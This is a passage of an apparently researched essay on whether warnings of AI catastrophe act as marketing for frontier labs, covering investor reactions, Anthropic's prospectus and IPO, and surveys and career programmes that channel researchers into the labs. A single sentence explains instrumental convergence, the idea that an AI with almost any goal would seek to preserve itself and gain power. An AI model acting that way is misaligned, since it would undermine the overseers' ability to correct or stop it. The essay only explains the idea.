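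The comparison with tobacco also lacks internal company papers, the evidence that made the case against tobacco so damning. Kayser-Bril has no equivalent record of AI executives agreeing on a plan, and he doubts that they held a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher who has worked on AI risk since before the labs existed, disputes the strongest form of the charge, that AI executives invented the danger to promote their products. Her evidence is mostly her own recollection. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky to hear a better case for worrying about AI. The next year she stayed for a few months with people who did worry about it, and counted about twenty of them in the southern Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010. She joined Yudkowsky's institute in 2014, a year before OpenAI was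 founded.

Her memories match the documents. The Singularity Institute had turned to the dangers of AI by 2005, and Shane Legg was lecturing on human extinction before he had a company to promote. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that many of the executives gave these warnings before they ran AI companies, and that experts outside the industry are just as concerned as those inside it. So the claim that companies invented the risk is false.

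Grace's reply doesn't rebut the claim that companies now profit from talking about the risk. A drug company can advertise its treatment by describing a disease that doctors discovered a century earlier. Proving that Altman or Dario Amodei is sincere wouldn't rebut the claim either, because a sincere person can also notice which of his beliefs appeal to investors.

Such warnings helped Hassabis and then Altman to win Musk's backing, but one anxious billionaire is a poor guide to what persuades other investors.

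Alexander also argues that the warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot, because a company that tells the government its product could kill everyone is inviting the government to take the product away. This is a strong objection to the idea that warnings of doom sell software. It is a weaker objection to the idea that large companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford, since a company with that aim would want to frighten the government enough to regulate the product but not enough to take it away.

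### What investors said in September 2026

September 2026 was an unusually good time to ask investors whether they cared about warnings of AI catastrophe, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it came shortly before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked several people in finance. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating agency S&P, answered "No" and said the end of civilisation didn't usually come up in meetings.

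Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, went further and explained how the danger could help the companies. If AI is that powerful, he argued, governments and businesses must buy AI to defend themselves against it, so spending that used to be optional becomes compulsory. He also thought a company selling its shares to investors would want the attention. This is the best support for the claim that warnings are marketing, because Singh's job is to value these businesses and he has no quarrel with them.

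Others Peck interviewed were less comfortable. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that opinions were "all over the map", and that some people feared the talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute their shares. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. Investors have a financial reason to focus on ordinary failures. The risk of extinction gives them no reason to prefer a different share, because no holding will pay out if AI ends the world.

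The Financial Times found more anxiety among investors a week or so later. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI灭绝论笼罩Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report, investors doubted that Anthropic could keep growing as fast, and the possibility that AI might destroy humanity weighed on the share sale, along with competition and price-conscious customers. But most of the details concerned competition and price, such as OpenAI winning back customers and cheaper open models improving.

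### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells them shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company says some of its own people share. Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

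The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is a poor measure of fear, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words on its risks. Lawyers also have a reason to include every risk, because shareholders can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out.

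Anthropic's choice of emphasis is more revealing. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. Anthropic was about to ask investors for a record sum, so if its executives had believed that warnings of catastrophe were their best sales pitch, they would probably have emphasised them in the filing.

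Two other parts of the filing better fit the charge that warnings are marketing. Ortutay reports that the founders told investors in a letter that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", so they did use the danger to explain why the company was special. And by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei cites the same ability as his reason for wanting the industry to slow down, so when he warns about it he is also describing what shareholders are paying for, whether or not he means to.

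Investors accepted unusual terms too. Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh investors' profits against a public purpose. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters. These terms would let the founders put safety ahead of profit, and investors either didn't mind or didn't expect them to do so often.

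### Money before and after the warnings

Labs raised far more money after the public warnings of 2023 than before. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and at more than $80 billion a year later. Amazon and Google made large commitments to Anthropic within five months of the statement on extinction, which Amodei had signed. If the warnings had strongly deterred investors, the labs should have struggled to raise money.

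But ChatGPT had just shown that people would pay for AI, and investors were equally keen on companies that didn't talk about extinction. Mistral raised about €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old and had no product. Six months later it was worth around $2 billion.

Anthropic's valuation also rose after the September 2026 warnings. In May it had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). In November it went public at $1.5 trillion. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83 (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026).

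Most of that 55% increase probably came from revenue growth. Around the time of the May round, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, so investors were paying roughly 20 times revenue. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for July to September as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, and $1.5 trillion is about 22 times that. The two revenue figures are measured slightly differently, so the small difference between the multiples means little. This leaves a little room for the warnings to have raised or lowered the valuation.

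The price was also at the bottom of the range of $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion that investors familiar with the company had given the Financial Times in September. Someone who thinks warnings deter investors could cite this, but the sceptics Krudy quotes had ordinary reasons for doubt. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald thought the valuation too high, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or Anthropic's protection from competitors.

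None of this evidence isolates the effect of the warnings on investment. Until November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were private, and their valuations changed only when they raised money or arranged a sale of shares. A new model, a good quarter and a resignation letter could all come between two valuations, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The closest thing to a test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was alarmingly good, as the marketing charge predicts, or been relieved that the company was improving its security. They may also have been reacting to a rumour, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found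 a way to break encryption with AI. The shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to show whether a 7% jump was unusual.

Better evidence should become available as trading continues. A researcher could measure how a lab's share price moved in the hour after each unexpected warning from its staff, then subtract the movement in other technology companies' share prices. Amodei's post would be a poor case because it combined a warning with a delay, a transfer of staff and a list of laws he wanted. A resignation by someone like Coxon would be a much better one.

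## Surveys of AI researchers' worries and job choices

Labs need researchers as well as money. A warning about catastrophe is unlikely to draw researchers to a frontier lab, or keep them away, unless they take it at least somewhat seriously. In surveys, the share of AI researchers who do ranges from 3% to 77%, depending on the question.

### Three surveys that seem to disagree

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk. More named people using AI to cause harm deliberately (11%), inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%).

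*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, found that 77% of the AI experts who responded thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, asks AI researchers to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. It has run its survey four times since 2016 but has not released the 2024 results. The median answer in 2023 was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the question's exact wording.

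| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | Probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median of 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 3,718 of whom answered this question | 7.6% started, about 4% counted | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
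| Field | Published 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students | 10% | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |

All three results could come from the same people. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5%, agree that colleagues should be concerned about it, and still name misinformation as the top worry because it is already happening. The UCL question records only each person's top worry, so it can't show how many people also have a given worry lower on their list.

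The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The coders used 51 categories and counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together these five categories come to at most 12%, and some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Karanam, who did most of the coding, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". She adds that few of the people who worried about misuse specified what kind, so some may have meant engineered pandemics and others exam cheating.

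Field's 77% probably exaggerates the concern. Agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned about something commits a respondent to very little, and 43% of the same sample agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Field also recruited some respondents through the safety fellowship and LinkedIn connections, and fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry.

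### The dispute over AI Impacts' wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. He thinks almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully.

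Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from effective altruist organisations.

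Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Her FAQ also partly answers Dietterich's complaint about assumptions. The extinction question in the table isn't conditional on anyone building human-level machines. A separate question that is conditional on this had the same median answer, 5%, so the assumption doesn't seem to explain the result.

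The FAQ discusses at more length whether worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid respondents $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Most persuasively, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Dietterich is a sceptic whose views kept him out of the sample, but Grace knows of only a few such cases.

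A more serious problem is that small changes in wording change the answers. AI Impacts randomly gave some respondents a narrower version of the question, about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the general question, even though extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Random assignment should have made the two groups' views similar, so the words about losing control probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid scenario to mind.

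The FAQ also mentions an experiment by other researchers in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. Grace notes that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that it is hard to see why someone who meant one in a million would write 5% instead of 0% or 1%.

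The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that most AI researchers don't rule out catastrophe, but poor evidence that a typical researcher has a settled estimate of 5% and would choose a job because of it. Even a researcher with a settled estimate might want to build AI if they thought extremely good outcomes were more likely than extremely bad ones. In 2023, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, and on average gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes and 23% to extremely good ones.

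### Whether warnings changed researchers' minds

On AI Impacts' main measure, researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise as risk advocacy spread, which suggests that the advocacy did not persuade many of them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that respondents in 2016 gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction risk.

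This is some evidence against a large effect, but the median isn't a sensitive measure. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so many of them would have to change their answers before the median moved from 5% to 10%. The field also grew a great deal over those seven years. Warnings could have made researchers already in the field more worried, while less worried newcomers brought the median back down.

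Support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2019, but the surveys defined it differently. In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported that 68% of researchers wanted more priority for AI safety in autumn 2019. Their definition included making systems more robust and more trustworthy, which an engineer who dismisses the risk of extinction could also support.

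Researchers also seem to have become keener to slow AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years and about 38% preferred faster. In the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

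The three questions differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable. For example, a person can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible without wanting anyone to slow down. Still, the most demanding position got the most support, which suggests that opinion really changed. Progress in AI, rather than advocacy, may have caused the change. The UCL team collected its answers before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the labs' own research.

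Field tested the effect of advocacy more directly. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings and measured their opinions before and after. Three warned about dangerous technology: a summary of the alignment problem by the well-known AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four readings had similar effects.

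Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each article, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect. The readings were also short excerpts, which resemble mass publicity more than the private persuasion that reached the labs' founders.

The least worried respondents in Field's survey also knew the least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain power. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. If so, advocacy could still persuade many researchers, but the correlation is weak, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

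About half of the researchers in the UCL survey thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. An advocate who convinces someone that AGI is coming may therefore make that person want faster development, even if the advocate meant to warn them. The survey can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't record where people got their belief in AGI.

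### What researchers say they would do

Few surveys of AI researchers have asked about their jobs. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) replied. Zhang's team asked respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In reply, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid it themselves.

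These answers show that moral objections could in principle deprive an employer of a large share of its researchers, but that the objections depend on the project. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed them working on military logistics. Frontier labs do many kinds of work, so a researcher who fears superintelligence might refuse to train the largest models but join the same company's safety team.

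People also tend to overestimate how much courage they will show. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. The cases aren't equivalent, because analysing footage is less objectionable than building autonomous weapons. But a dozen resignations is so far below 31% of staff that a lab facing a similar protest should expect far fewer departures than survey answers suggest.

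Zhang and colleagues didn't ask whether respondents would refuse to build an AI that might escape human control. Most researchers would have found that question far-fetched in 2019. It is much more practical for lab employees in 2026, and the earlier answers about weapons are no substitute for asking it now.

It is hard to infer people's views from their signatures on an open letter. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023). They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Others were worried about misinformation,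 lost jobs or the power of a few companies, and wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public.

The interviews probably overrepresent people with complicated reasons for signing, and they include no one who refused to sign. Even so, they suggest that a signature does not necessarily reflect a belief in extinction from AI. The same caution applies to the July 2026 statement by lab employees, which had more than 1,300 signatories by September, according to Fortune (2026).

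Two signatories of the pause letter disagreed about how such letters affect the people who build AI. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies an excuse to be cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought nobody with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way. If Perilli is right, public warnings mostly deter people who never had much ambition to build AGI.

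Students are a better group for studying deterrence because most haven't chosen a career. In 2024 the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked students about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. About 40% of the 273 who answered agreed with it, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters a year earlier, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The student survey also covered careers, but mainly how AI would affect job prospects, which worried about half the students. It didn't establish whether fear of catastrophe would make them avoid a frontier lab or apply to one. Agreeing with the statement is compatible with building AI, since the heads of the top labs had signed it.

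### Why averages across the field say little about the labs

Frontier labs employ a small fraction of the world's AI researchers, so a field-wide average could hide almost any pattern within them. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were 100,000 AI researchers and 3% of them feared extinction above everything else, those 3,000 people would be enough to staff a large lab. That is equivalent to more than half of Anthropic's headcount in July 2026.

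Suppose the frontier labs employ 5,000 of the 100,000 researchers. If 1,000 of the worried people work there, 20% of lab researchers have this fear, compared with about 2% of everyone else. If none of them do, the figure for the labs is zero. The average for the field is 3% either way, so it can't show whether the warnings drew worried people into the labs or kept them out.

Karanam's finding that the 3% was about the same in industry and academia narrows the range a little. If 20,000 of the imaginary researchers work in industry, 600 of them are worried. Even if all 600 worked at frontier labs, they would make up only 12% of the researchers there. But the real figure for industry is based on very few people. Only 23% of UCL's respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and some of those worked for governments. If this group answered the open question as often as everyone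 else, 3% of those who answered is about 26 people, most of whom probably didn't work at a frontier lab.

Surveys that recruit researchers through their published papers may also miss many of the people who matter most. Frontier labs keep much of their research secret, and some of their engineers never publish. Zhang and colleagues found that people who responded to their survey were more likely to work in academia than those who didn't.

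The little evidence available suggests that opinion inside the labs differs from opinion outside them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes 25 interviews about the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself. Researchers at frontier labs discussed this regularly with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to. Academics were consistently sceptical. As with the July signatories, the lab researchers may have held their views before they joined or acquired them at work. If they acquired them at work, those views can't have attracted them to the job.

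### The missing survey

No published survey appears to cover why employees of frontier labs joined them. The closest is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. AIWI has invited staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division to describe their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. It plans to publish a report, but its list of topics doesn't include why people joined. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, from May 2026, proposes a survey that would measure lab researchers' willingness to leave, by asking them about a walkout that would take place only if enough of them pledged to join.

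The labs could ask their own employees why they joined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that xAI has said it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, and a lab could easily add this question. But it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing answer. An outside group would have to verify that respondents worked at a lab without identifying them. AIWI tries to do this by asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

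A good survey would begin with an open question, such as "Why did you take this job?", before mentioning catastrophe. If employees were first shown a list of reasons that included preventing extinction, many would tick that one because it sounds admirable. The next question would be what they would be doing if they hadn't taken the job. Joining another frontier lab would be evidence of sorting between labs, while becoming a doctor or a physicist would be much better evidence of attraction to the field. New employees should answer in their first week, before they learn how their colleagues explain why they came. Training programmes in AI safety already ask participants what changed their careers, but those answers leave out the many lab employees who never took part in one.

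Even a perfect survey of employees would leave out people whom the warnings had kept from joining a lab. The labs know who turned down their offers and could ask them why. People who never applied would be harder to find because no lab has a list of them. A researcher could survey everyone who finished a doctorate in machine learning at a few large universities in a given year, asking whether they had considered working at a frontier lab and what decided their choice.

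## Career advice and training programmes as a route into the labs

Career advisers and training programmes help people with a general worry about AI find related jobs, sometimes at companies that build it. They also survey the people they help, but they have a stake in the answers, which they use to judge their own success and attract donations.

### From a worry to a job

The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free individual advice, makes a podcast and runs a job board. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview from May 2026, co-founder Ben Todd traces it to a talk at Oxford in 2010. About 24 people came, and he says roughly six of them eventually changed their lives completely. The founders noticed AI early partly because they happened to know Nick Bostrom in Oxford. Bostrom's arguments therefore reached some people as career advice, whether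 or not they read his book.

University groups often reach people early, through weekly dinners and reading groups. Older members then push newcomers to apply for a research fellowship such as MATS, which pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for 12 weeks. MATS pays a $15,000 stipend, plus housing and $12,000 for computing. Its mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a fellow may spend the summer working with someone from a lab that later hires them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers.

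Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), one of its grantmakers reports that the team responsible for bringing people into the field gave away more than $150 million in 2025. MATS, 80,000 Hours and many university groups received grants. The reasoning is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime impact.

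The foundation has close ties to Anthropic, where its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but that Anthropic is managing to compete while putting safety first. Joe Carlsmith also moved from the foundation to Anthropic, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. These ties are a reason to read the foundation's evidence carefully, but they don't show that it steers recruits to Anthropic. The grantmaker argues that many of the people now joining Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting programmes to recruit others.

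### How the advice on lab jobs changed

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* called lab work an important option. It said many roles could do a lot to reduce the risk, though some could do substantial harm. The 80,000 Hours job board also listed lab vacancies outside the safety teams. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives examples such as prompt engineer and IT support, which the board described as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Ellen complained that readers could click straight through to an application without seeing any warning. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings, but a staff member replied that a lab job could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

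The advice became more cautious in August 2024. Koehler (2024) explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that the events of the previous year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. OpenAI's board had failed to remove Sam Altman, and several senior safety researchers had resigned. OpenAI had also used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

80,000 Hours now tells readers to avoid most jobs at frontier companies, including capabilities research, sales, fundraising and human resources. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company's success. It still recommends safety research, information security and some policy jobs. Staff have since said that the job board doesn't list capabilities jobs at frontier companies.

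This version was still online in September 2026, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". Todd used the same words in May. He thinks the labs are among the best places for technical safety research, partly because researchers there can get their ideas into the product. But he finds it suspiciously convenient when people conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wants them to have a concrete plan for their work there.

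Todd also discussed "ten people on the inside", the idea that even at a reckless company, a handful of worried employees could push through the safety measures that are most valuable and need the fewest resources. He would like every lab to have some such employees, but he says that most people who disagree with their employer's mission last only a couple of years.

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was advising people who already worked at frontier labs as well as helping others to join them. Its *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have rare influence and may soon lose it. It praises current OpenAI staff who challenged the company over its political activities. It also encourages them to consider what they could do after leaving, and gives two former OpenAI employees as examples: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded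 the AI Futures Project.

### Whether the programmes change careers

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. The respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and some worked at AI labs. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding.

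| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

These figures probably overstate the programmes' influence. The grantmaker acknowledges that it found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that respondents may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. The results mostly describe careers that changed between 2020 and 2022, when MATS had barely started.

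A bigger problem is that nearly everyone in the sample had already entered the field or was close to it. A student who joined a university group, heard the arguments and became a dentist would not have received the survey. The survey therefore can't measure what share of a group's members changed course, only how many of the people who changed course give the group some credit.

The influence of personal contact is hard to separate from that of books, though the table might seem to show that contact matters more. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard and then joined a weekly discussion of existential risk in a dining hall, so he might name either the book or the discussion as the influence.

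The grantmaker also collected career stories, choosing people whose work seemed valuable. Neel Nanda's story is the best evidence that these programmes can bring someone into a frontier lab from outside AI. As a student at Cambridge, he was "pretty sure" he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try AI safety before he was certain about it, and introduced him to people who did such work at the labs. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but took a year of safety internships instead. He then joined Anthropic and now works at Google DeepMind.

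Other people in the post describe a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who works at the foundation, thinks that having friends at Oxford who already cared about AI safety sped things up by about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have found his way into AI policy eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Someone can sincerely name a programme as a top influence even if they would have entered the field a year later without it.

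Several people interrupted their studies to work on or learn about AI safety. Adam Kaufman did a MATS fellowship at Redwood Research, an independent safety group, then took time off from Harvard to work there and has stayed since. Max Nadeau took a semester off for an internship at Redwood. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research wasn't for her and later founded a conference on AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, paused his doctorate in machine learning to join MATS. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and says it "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS.

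None of these four went to a frontier lab. Hobbhahn had chosen machine learning to prepare for safety work, so his worry about AI led him to learn skills the labs wanted and then to work elsewhere. The grantmaker picked these stories, so they can't show how common this is.

### Where MATS fellows went

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two more chose that answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Of the three, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment. The third worked at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety.

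More recent figures are similar for safety work. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active. But a commenter on the grantmaker's post, who calls the fellows "our alumni", says MATS's long-term career data show eight people in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Combined with the 80% figure, that would put about 10% of alumni in capabilities, far more than the 2024 survey found. Some may have changed jobs after the survey, and some who felt awkward about working on capabilities may not have answered it.

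If the same shares applied to all 446 fellows MATS had trained by 2026, about 357 would work on safety and 45 on capabilities. The labs employ thousands of people, so 45 is a small addition to their staff, though even a few people could matter a lot on a pretraining team. The published percentages don't separate safety teams at frontier labs from independent institutes, so they don't show how many fellows joined a frontier lab.

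Getting into a lab was hard, at least in 2024. That spring some MATS fellows stayed on for a longer period of research, and most of them hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join one and succeeded. By December, a third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing doctorates, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job.

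Fellows can also use what they gain from MATS in capabilities work. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), introducing them to professional contacts (24) and getting them a reference from a mentor (21). MATS warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

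MATS tries to select people who want to work on safety for the right reasons. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that part of the 2026 application scored how closely a candidate's ranking of AI risks matched a reference list. This probably keeps some people from using the fellowship as a shortcut to capabilities work, but it makes the programme's effect harder to measure, because people who already cared enough to pass the test might have gone into safety without MATS.

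MATS could estimate how much its fellowship affects careers by comparing where the last people to receive offers and the rejected applicants at the top of the waiting list worked two years later. The two groups were probably much alike, so if 80% of the first and 70% of the second worked in safety, the fellowship would have raised the share by about ten percentage points.

Some people in the field think that sending a few fellows into capabilities is an acceptable downside. One commenter on the grantmaker's post imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that added 500 to each side. The safety field would grow by half and capabilities by only 5%, so the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the main danger is that powerful AI arrives before anyone can control it, the extra 500 capabilities researchers still make it arrive sooner, and the programme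 is worthwhile only if the 500 new safety researchers more than make up for the lost time.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, started Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company set out to automate every job in the economy. Fortune describes Epoch as a watchdog that studies what drives AI and how it might affect the economy. Epoch had taken money from funders of safety work, and many people in the field assumed it existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

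Holly Elmore, director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (Arab Times, 2025) reports that an Epoch director also responded sarcastically in public and that critics feared for the institute's reputation. Others pointed out that Barnett had been open for years about disagreeing with the usual arguments for AI risk, so his move shouldn't have surprised anyone.

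The safer-hands argument may explain why someone who fears AI catastrophe decides to build AI. Mechanize's founders are better described as people who knew the case for alarm well and rejected much of it. AI safety funding had helped to pay for an institute where they studied AI progress and built their reputations. Risk advocacy can thus support builders without changing anyone's mind. In this case, the support probably had a limited effect on who builds frontier systems, because Mechanize aimed to supply training material and tests for AI models, and the frontier labs had other suppliers.

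### The dispute over capabilities jobs

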